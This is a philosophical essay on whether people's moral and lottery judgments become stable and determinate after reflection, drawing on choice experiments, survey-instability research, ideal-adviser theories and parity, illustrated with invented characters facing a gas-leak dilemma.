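Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked 110 people which *axioms*, or general rules of consistent choice, they wanted their decisions to follow. Anyone who selected a rule agreed to have some choices made for them according to it, with real money at stake. On average, about 85% selected each of six standard rules, while about 10% selected rules that required the opposite. Participants then chose between lotteries, and often broke the rules they had selected. Finally, they saw each conflict and could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do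 nothing.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Keep your choice if a rejected option disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Choose the lottery with better odds of a high prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
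| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The six opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(The remaining participants changed both, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.)

Ana breaks the rule in the top row when she gives two answers about the gas leak. Of the people who selected that rule, 46% broke it within a single session. When they saw the conflict, they usually changed a choice and never simply abandoned the rule. So most people seem to think it is a mistake to contradict themselves about the same gamble.

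People may also change their choices because the experimenter seems to expect it, and the study included the opposite rules to check for this. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data rule by rule. They found that people were more likely to change their choices to fit the standard rule than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules, those in the second and third rows of the table. They confirmed the result for disappearing options in a new experiment with 451 people, though the effects were smaller. The rule about making the same choice every time failed their test, but there were only seven conflicts with its opposite, so it had little chance of passing.

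A more serious objection is that the experiment gave people little reason to stand by their choices. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) left out the opposite rules, whose presence may have made the standard ones look better by comparison. It also used lotteries that gave people a possible reason to break the rules. For example, the lottery with the better odds might pay nothing in the circumstances where the other one would have paid €30, and someone might reasonably want to avoid that regret. Among clearly classifiable violations, about 70% were intentional, meaning that people kept the choice and ended up rejecting the rule, and only 30% were mistakes by the person's own standards. Whether people revise therefore depends partly on which considerations the experiment brings to their attention, and the same is probably true of moral reflection.

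### Consistent today, different next month

People who remove contradictions from their choices in one session may still choose differently in the next. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tested both consistency within a session and stability between sessions. They had 596 students make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement and described the same investments in seven ways. One screen might show a 50% chance of reaching a second 50% gamble, while another showed the resulting 25% chances directly.

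If a student's choices on two matching screens conflicted, the experimenters showed both screens together and asked whether it made sense to choose differently on them. The student could then change one choice, both or neither. The experimenters also showed pairs on which the student's choices already agreed, to check whether people would change their choices merely because someone asked. Two to four weeks later, 237 students returned and repeated the whole procedure.

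These 237 students revised 46% of the conflicting pairs to make them match, but changed only 1.9% of the pairs that already matched. The most common reasons they gave for revising were that they had made a mistake at first (46%) and that answering the questions had changed what they wanted (38%). The table compares the effect on contradictions with the effect on agreement between sessions.

| Measure | Initial choices | Reconsidered choices |
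|---|---|---|
| Conflicts, as a share of those possible | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Same choice in both sessions | 68.1% | 72.2% |
| Same choice in both sessions, if the sums of money were also the same | 72.5% | 77.7% |

(The figures for conflicts come from the start of the first session and the end of the second.)

Conflicts fell by almost two-thirds, while agreement between sessions rose by only four or five percentage points. Both can happen because a student who chooses the safe investment throughout one session and the risky one throughout the next has no conflicts, even though the two sessions disagree. With the same sums of money, the formulas for two possible answers put the ceiling on prediction between 73% and 84% for an initial choice and between 78% and 87% for a reconsidered one. If moral judgments behave similarly, considered judgments will be somewhat more stable than ordinary answers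 but will still vary.

The comparison may understate the benefit, because the students had already reconsidered similar choices once before they made their initial choices in the second session. They started the second session with fewer conflicts than they had at the start of the first, but more than they had at the end of the first.

Reconsidering shifted choices slightly towards the riskier investments. Benjamin and colleagues think this happened mainly because students made fewer errors, since in their statistical model most students preferred the riskier options all along. They also looked for a description of the choice that would reveal in advance what students would choose after reconsidering. They expected the simpler descriptions to do this, but no description did. A predictor therefore could not have used a student's answer to the simplest version of the question in place of the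 reconsidered answer.

Reflection did not reduce one kind of conflict. Students sometimes chose differently depending on whether they had turned down a safe option earlier in the plan, and the rate was about 14% both before and after they reconsidered. The earlier option may have mattered to some of them, in which case their choices were not inconsistent.

A few older experiments in Benjamin and colleagues' review are closer to morality because they used choices about saving lives. Miller and Fagley (1991) had people write down reasons before choosing, which eliminated the effect of wording. Writing down reasons reduced the effect without eliminating it in three experiments by Sieck and Yates (1997), which also included other gambles. In two other studies, people saw the "lives saved" and "lives lost" descriptions together, and the share who chose the gamble fell between the shares who chose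 it when each description was shown alone. Having to state reasons may therefore help more than an instruction to think, but none of these results shows whether individuals would have given the same answer a month later.

### Arguments and counterexamples

Ana might also come across a new argument on the evening of the gas leak. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) told people about consensual incest between adults and gave them either a strong or a weak argument in its defence. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one did, but only when they had extra time to deliberate. Reflection thus made people more responsive to the quality of an argument, as it should. The experiment measured verdicts within a single session, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted.

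Most people strongly endorse the principle of saving the greatest number. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) presented people with a dilemma in which the great majority reject the act that would save the most lives. Afterwards people endorsed the principle less strongly, and the change persisted for several hours, which is much shorter than the week between rounds in the dilemma study.

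In the lottery experiment, people who resolved a conflict between their choices and a standard rule usually kept the rule and changed their choices. In Horne and colleagues' experiment, a verdict on one case instead weakened people's belief in a moral rule. The difference may come from the examples, since most people feel more strongly about killing someone than about a lottery ticket. But it shows that even someone who knows a person's principles and verdicts can't predict how the person will reconcile them without also knowing which the person will give up.

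### Telling the outcomes apart

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to start with either the "save" or the "kill" wording of the gas leak. Everyone then reflects at length on both descriptions and gives a verdict. A month later, they all judge the case again with the two descriptions side by side. The table shows what to expect under each possible outcome.

| What reflection does | Gap between groups after reflecting | Gap a month later | People who keep their verdict |
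|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the variation | None | None | Nearly all |
| Leaves the variation | Perhaps large | None | Far fewer |
| Fixes each verdict at a point that depends on the start | Large | Large | Nearly all |

The 2015 experiment on philosophers measured only the gap that remained after brief reflection. It had no later session, so nobody can tell whether those philosophers would have kept their verdicts or changed them again the following week. The earlier finding about the doctrine of double effect suggests how a starting point could have lasting effects, since someone who adopts a principle to fit a verdict may later use the principle to defend that verdict. But that finding did not recur, and neither study followed people over time.

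Nielsen and Rehbeck's lottery experiment also ended on the day people revised their choices. Horne and colleagues did question people again, but they tested whether a counterexample changes a belief, and a lasting change in one direction is compatible with any of the three outcomes.

The retirement study comes closest to testing whether reflection makes judgments stable, because it has a second session. Agreement of 72–78% shows that reconsidering did not remove all the variation, and seems to count against the idea that each student had settled on a firm choice. However, the second session restarted the process with the questions shuffled, so a student whose conclusions depended entirely on the starting point could also have changed them for that reason.

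The data might still separate these explanations. In each session, a third of the students saw the seven descriptions in a fixed order, a third saw them in reverse and the rest saw them in a random order. By chance, about 50 of the 237 returning students should have had the same non-random order both times, and about 50 should have had opposite orders. If the starting point matters, students who had the same order should agree with their earlier reconsidered choices more often than students who had opposite orders. With groups this small, only a large difference would be detectable.

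Even a clear result would concern choices about money. Many people accept that their choices between lotteries should follow certain rules, and can recognise when they have broken one. In ethics, people often disagree about whether two cases call for the same verdict. A philosopher who judges Switch and Footbridge differently may be drawing a correct distinction, and the instructions to reflect made people more likely to judge the two differently. Cases that differ only in wording avoid this problem. Researchers could show Ana that she called flipping the same switch "permissible" under one wording and "wrong" under another, ask her to reconsider, and repeat the question a month later. None of these studies did this with a moral dilemma.

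## Whether an unstable judgment is an indeterminate one

A sceptic might say that if Ana keeps contradicting herself about the gas leak, there is no such thing as what she really thinks about it. The argument has three premises:

1. A person's verdict on a case varies with conditions that are irrelevant to it, such as the wording of the question.
2. Nothing about the person privileges one set of conditions, or one route of reflection, over the others.
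3. A considered judgment is determinate only if the privileged conditions all yield one verdict.

If the premises are true, the person has no determinate considered judgment about the case, so no prediction of that judgment can be correct.

Three invented people help to test the argument. Each of them might call pushing the switch "permissible" or "wrong", with equal chances overall.

- Carl wavers at random, whatever the wording.
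- Dina says "permissible" whenever the question mentions saving five workers and "wrong" whenever it mentions killing one.
- Emil gives a firm verdict after an evening of reflection, but which one depends on where he starts. If he thinks about the gas leak first, he concludes "permissible". If he first thinks about the surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs, he concludes "wrong". Either way, he gives the same verdict every time someone asks him afterwards.

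### Does wavering show that someone has no view?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong write that people whose judgments change arbitrarily seem to lack any underlying moral values that guide those judgments. This doesn't follow from the changes alone, because random variation around a fixed disposition would also produce them.

Political scientists have argued about the same problem for decades. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, took people's changing answers about major political issues as evidence that many of them had no real opinion and answered more or less at random. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated instead that nearly all the inconsistency came from vague question wording and response categories.

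Asking everyone the same question twice cannot show whether people who change their answers have no opinion or sometimes misstate the one they have. Suppose 23% of people change their answer to a yes-or-no question. This could happen if 46% have no opinion and choose at random with equal odds, while the other 54% never change. It could also happen if everyone has a lasting opinion and states it correctly about 87% of the time. The table shows how many people would give the same answer every time.

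| Times asked | 46% have no opinion | Everyone has an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 77% |
| 3 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| 4 | 60% | 57% |
| 10 | 54% | 24% |

The third answer adds nothing, and it takes many more to separate the two explanations clearly.

Other researchers have therefore compared different kinds of people. If vague questions cause the changes, well-informed people should change their answers about as often as everyone else. General political knowledge makes only a modest difference, but Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, found a much larger difference between people who knew where the presidential candidates stood and people who didn't. They used an American survey that asked 475 people the same four economic questions in 1972 and 1976. The correlation between people's overall scores in the two years was 0.88 among those who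 placed the candidates correctly on all four issues both times, and 0.36 among those who got none right. Both groups answered the same questions, so vague wording alone is an unlikely explanation. Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20–40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

However, they point out that some people may recall their party's position when a survey asks for their own. Such people would look very consistent without having thought about the issue. Neither stable nor unstable answers therefore prove whether someone has a considered judgment.

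In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) reject both Converse's and Achen's explanations. In 53 online surveys, they asked people an identical question twice within a few minutes, and on average 23% gave different answers. Rewriting four older survey questions to fix known flaws did not significantly affect how often people changed their answers. They attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people decide, even when their beliefs stay the same.

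In eight experiments, researchers told participants how likely each of two candidates was to be the better one for them and the country. In one experiment, candidate A had a three-in-four chance, and participants voted in four separate contests. Voting for A every time gives the best chance of being right, but 45% of participants didn't vote consistently. The average across the eight experiments was about 50%. Some participants may have been hedging or found it odd to give the same answer four times, so these figures probably overstate the role of chance. Still, they make it plausible that answers can vary while the underlying view stays fixed.

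Alternatively, people may hold conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind, as Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed. Carl might think of the five workers on one day and of the one worker on another. His quick answers would then be unstable, but he might reach the same verdict whenever he thought of all the considerations together.

Even if Converse was right about many people, having no opinion *yet* is different from having no determinate considered judgment. Someone who has never thought about who should get a kidney may answer at random today but reach the same verdict every time she thinks it through. The sceptic's argument works only if the variation remains under whatever conditions count as good ones, so the second premise is crucial.

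### Preferences constructed on the spot

The best-known evidence for the second premise comes from psychologists who argue that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, compares many preferences to the pitches in an old joke about a baseball umpire, who says they are nothing until he calls them.

He and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in a Las Vegas casino. They offered gamblers a bet that was very likely to win 12 chips and another that had a one-in-six chance of winning 79. People chose the two bets about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer one put a higher price on the other. One explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chances of winning.

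An experiment that Slovic ran with Amos Tversky and Shmuel Sattath is closer to moral judgment. People considered two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. It would be arbitrary to call either method the true measure of what people prefer. Slovic quotes the suggestion that researchers who ask people to value things like clean air should work as "architects", not "archaeologists", because they are helping people form values instead of uncovering existing ones.

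But a judgment can be constructed on the spot and still be determinate. Few people have memorized the product of 17 and 24, yet everyone who works it out correctly gets 408. A judgment is determinate when all the good ways of constructing it lead to the same verdict. The road safety experiment shows that two quick methods lead to different preferences, but it doesn't show what people would prefer after seeing that the methods conflict.

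People also seem to construct their preferences from a fairly stable baseline. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they made a decision, then returned to their starting level within a week, and in one experiment within 15 minutes. They infer that people construct preferences to suit the decision at hand. The return also suggests that the baseline lasts, although it need not be what people would endorse on reflection.

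### A reasoner who makes no mistakes

One could reject the second premise by saying that conditions free of mistakes are privileged. On this view, Dina's real judgment is whatever she would say if she reasoned perfectly. Many economists treat inconsistent choices similarly, trying to work out what the person would have chosen without the mistakes.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each person's faulty psychology. They see no reason to think such an agent exists, or that removing a person's mistakes would leave a single set of preferences. In one experiment, students valued a coffee mug at about $7 if they already owned it and about $3 if they were choosing between the mug and money. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show which price is the mistake.

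Their main example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine a being called SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be, but this may not determine how much health and enjoyment each matter. If it doesn't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front. If a rational being had to rank the two, as a critic could insist, SuperReasoner might have to invent a ranking, and we would learn nothing about Joe from it.

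*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the economists' approach by arguing that it doesn't need an inner agent. The paper appeals to *structural rationality*, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not the process that produced them. This answers the psychological objection, but coherence alone doesn't settle what Dina thinks, because she would be coherent whether she called pushing the switch "permissible" under both wordings or "wrong" under both.

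Moral verdicts also differ from choices of food. SuperReasoner can choose the cake without judging that it is better, but he cannot call the same act permissible under one description and wrong under another without contradicting himself. If his reasons did not settle whether the act was wrong, he would have to say so under both descriptions. A survey that offers only "permissible" and "wrong" would prevent him from giving that answer.

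### What behaviour cannot show

The AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's preferences from her errors. They describe behaviour as the result of a *reward function* R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns her wants into actions, mistakes included. If π is everything she would do in every possible situation, then

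p(R) = π.

For any R whatsoever, there is a planner that produces exactly the same π. At least five combinations explain Dina's answers:

| Dina's real view | How she turns it into answers |
|---|---|
| Pushing is wrong | The "save" wording misleads her |
| Pushing is permissible | The "kill" wording misleads her |
| Right and wrong depend on the wording | She makes no mistakes |
| The opposite of whatever she says | She always gets it backwards |
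| She has no view | She reacts to the words out of habit |

More answers will not help, because all five explanations predict the same answers to every question. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help much either. Any full account of Dina's view and her mistakes determines all her answers, so it cannot be much simpler than a description of those answers. The last three explanations add almost nothing to that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions cannot be learned from observing behaviour.

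This supports the second premise less than it seems to. The theorem limits what an observer can infer from behaviour, so other facts about Dina might still settle her real view. It also concerns hidden preferences, whereas a considered judgment is what someone would say in good conditions. Researchers can try to create those conditions and record what she says. But they have to decide which conditions are good, and for that they still need an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for.

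A person's own standards can rule out some of their answers. Dina would probably agree, whichever wording she read, that someone judging the case should know about both the five workers and the one, and that the choice of words should not decide the matter. If so, her own standards rule out answers she gives after reading only half of the description. Most people's standards also rule out answers given while drunk or after misreading the question.

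Her standards may also vary with the conditions, and Bernheim and Rangel raised a similar worry about asking people which of their choices to trust. One solution is to count only the standards that she accepts under all the conditions in dispute. Some will probably pass, which would make the second premise false as it stands. But these standards are mostly about what to avoid. They are unlikely to settle whether Emil should think about the gas leak or the surgeon first, so more than one route of reflection may remain.

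### Ideal advisers

Some philosophers have tried to find a single privileged standpoint by imagining an improved version of the person. Peter Railton holds that what is good for Ana is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want for her as she actually is. Such *ideal-adviser* accounts usually concern a person's good, but they could also be used to define her considered moral judgments.

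David Sobel objected in 1994 that a single adviser may not be able to have full information. To compare two very different lives, the adviser would need to know what each is like from the inside. If she lived through them one after the other, the first would affect how she experienced the second. If she forgot the first before starting the second, she would still have to remember both at the end to compare them, and it is unclear why her reaction at that moment should be the right one. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that someone who had absorbed all this experience might no longer be recognisably the same person. Ana could then reasonably ask why that person's opinion should count as her own.

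These objections are much stronger for some questions than for others. A healthy person who says she would never want to live on a ventilator may be unable to imagine how she would feel after a year on one, and the experience might change her values. But a person could learn everything relevant about the gas leak in a few minutes, without having to live several lives, and spend the rest of the evening thinking about it.

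The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises an objection that applies even to modest reflection. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he points out that a person can be idealised in many ways, for example by learning the same things in a different order, and that the resulting selves may disagree. If Ana wants to defer to her idealised self, she first has to decide which one. Carlsmith suggests that at some point she may have to choose what to value instead of discovering it.

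Idealising the adviser further involves a trade-off. If she had thought for a thousand years, she might be less affected by what she happened to read first, but she would also be less like Ana. An evening of reflection keeps the judgment recognisably Ana's, though it may still depend on where she started.

### When every acceptable route agrees

We can turn the third premise into a definition. A person's considered judgment about a case is determinate when every acceptable route of reflection leads to the same verdict, and indeterminate otherwise. A route is acceptable if it gives her the facts and is not ruled out by the standards she accepts. Some philosophers treat vague words in a similar way. A man who is two metres tall counts as tall wherever we might sensibly draw the line, but whether a man of 1.78 metres counts as tall depends on where we draw it, and nothing requires us to draw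 it in any particular place.

Agreement among *most* routes would be a weaker condition, but it would depend on how the routes are counted. They have no natural unit, so splitting one into several slightly different versions could change the majority. Another option is to count whatever the person would conclude if she reflected tonight. There may well be a fact about this, but it could depend on which page she happened to read first.

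The definition has to allow for some noise, or almost every judgment would be indeterminate because of an occasional slip. If every acceptable route led Ana to "wrong" nine times out of ten, we could reasonably say that the routes agree and treat the occasional "permissible" as noise. If one route usually led to "wrong" and another usually led to "permissible", they would disagree. There is no exact point at which the odds become one-sided enough to count as agreement, so some judgments will be borderline.

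On this view, a person's moral judgment can be indeterminate in some cases and determinate in others. Nearly everyone gave the same answer every time to the easy kidney pairs, and it is hard to think of an acceptable route that would lead them to prefer the patient who was worse in almost every respect. Judgments about the gas leak may be indeterminate. But even if a sceptic showed that someone has no determinate judgment about the gas leak, that person could still have determinate judgments about lying or theft.

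Determinacy also depends on which routes are acceptable. Accepting another route can create a conflict between the judgments they lead to, but can't remove one. Two people can therefore agree on how Emil would respond to every possible evening of reflection and still disagree about whether he has a determinate judgment, if only one of them thinks it acceptable to start with the surgeon.

### Ignorance, indifference and parity

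A judgment can be determinate even if nobody knows what it is. If every acceptable route of reflection would lead Ana to "wrong", then "wrong" is her considered judgment. If her judgment is indeterminate, reflecting along one route would show only where that route leads.

*Indifference* is a settled judgment that two options are equally good. Suppose Ana always concludes that two kidney patients have equal claims. Her considered judgment is determinate, and a prediction of "equal" is correct, even though no predictor can do better than chance on which patient she will pick.

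The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can also be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. She uses a test based on small improvements. Suppose Ana thinks neither patient A nor patient B has the stronger claim. If their claims were exactly equal, any slight strengthening of A's claim should make it stronger than B's. Suppose Ana then learns that the transplant would give A one more month of life than she had thought. If she agrees that this strengthens A's claim but still doesn't think it is stronger than B's, she cannot have thought the claims were equal.

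The test rules out equality but doesn't establish parity, because the patients might be incomparable, or it might be vague which of them has the stronger claim, as John Broome argues about many such cases. If every acceptable route would lead Ana to conclude that the patients are on a par, parity is her determinate judgment. Her judgment is indeterminate if some routes would lead her to favour A and others B.

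Noise can make indifference look like parity. Suppose Ana is indifferent between patients A and B, but her impression of how their claims compare fluctuates from day to day. The table shows how often she would choose A after improvements of different sizes to A's claim, measured in standard deviations of that fluctuation. For comparison, it also shows the choices of someone whose judgment has no noise, but who considers the patients on a par and picks at random until the improvement reaches one on the same scale.

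| Improvement to A | Indifferent, with noise | On a par, without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 50% |
| 2 | 98% | 100% |

Reliably detecting a change from 50% to 54% would take about 2,500 answers to each version of the question. With fewer, the extra month could easily seem to make no difference. Yet if Ana saw the two versions of patient A side by side, she would almost always prefer the one who gains the extra month, because nothing else differs. Together, these two results form the pattern that suggests parity.

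Testing improvements of several sizes would help, because indifference with noise predicts a gradual rise from the start. But the judgments of people who consider two patients on a par are also likely to be noisy, which would make parity harder to distinguish from indifference. It would also help to let people answer that neither claim is stronger, and then ask whether an extra month would make one stronger. Slovic's results give another reason for caution. He had people adjust pairs of options until they were equally attractive and then choose between them. They tended to pick the option that was better on the more important feature, rather than choosing at random as indifferent people might.

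### What a predictor could be right about

A predictor can be right about Carl's next quick answer at most half the time, unless it knows what tips his decision that day. Whether he has a determinate considered judgment depends on where reflection leads him. If every acceptable way of reflecting leads him to conclude that pushing is wrong, a predictor could be right about his considered judgment every time. The same is true if he always concludes that the reasons on each side are equally strong, provided the predictor can give that answer. But if every acceptable way of reflecting is equally likely to convince him that pushing is permissible or that it is wrong, he has no determinate verdict. A predictor could then be right about those odds and about his lack of a determinate verdict.

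Knowing the wording improves predictions of Dina's next answer from chance to certainty. But she would reject an answer based on half of the description, so her considered judgment depends on what she concludes with both halves in front of her. If she always concludes "wrong", that judgment is determinate, even though she says "permissible" every time she reads the "save" wording alone. If her conclusion still depends on which half she reads first, she is in the same position as Emil.

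Emil is the hardest case because he looks so consistent. Anyone who questioned him only after his evening of reflection would get the same answer each time and could predict his later answers without error. But he would have reached the opposite conclusion from the other starting point. If both starting points are acceptable, he had no determinate considered judgment before he began reflecting. A predictor could still be right that he would reach "permissible" from one start and "wrong" from the other, but would be mistaken to report either verdict as what he really thinks.

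After the evening, Emil has a view, and he may be entitled to treat it as his own, since people's opinions always depend partly on what they happened to read and whom they happened to meet. However, he might doubt his verdict if he learned that starting with the surgeon would have led him to the opposite one. Deliberating with this information may be better by his own standards, and it could lead him to the same verdict whichever case he considered first. Researchers should therefore tell people like Emil that the other order would have changed their verdict before concluding that their judgment is indeterminate.

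This matters for systems that help people form a view. Keswani and colleagues suggest that if someone's preferences are not yet well formed, an AI system should keep showing them cases and follow the preferences that eventually emerge. This might reveal a verdict that someone like Carl would reach whatever order he saw the cases in. But the system would decide Emil's verdict by choosing which case to show him first, and could then predict it perfectly.
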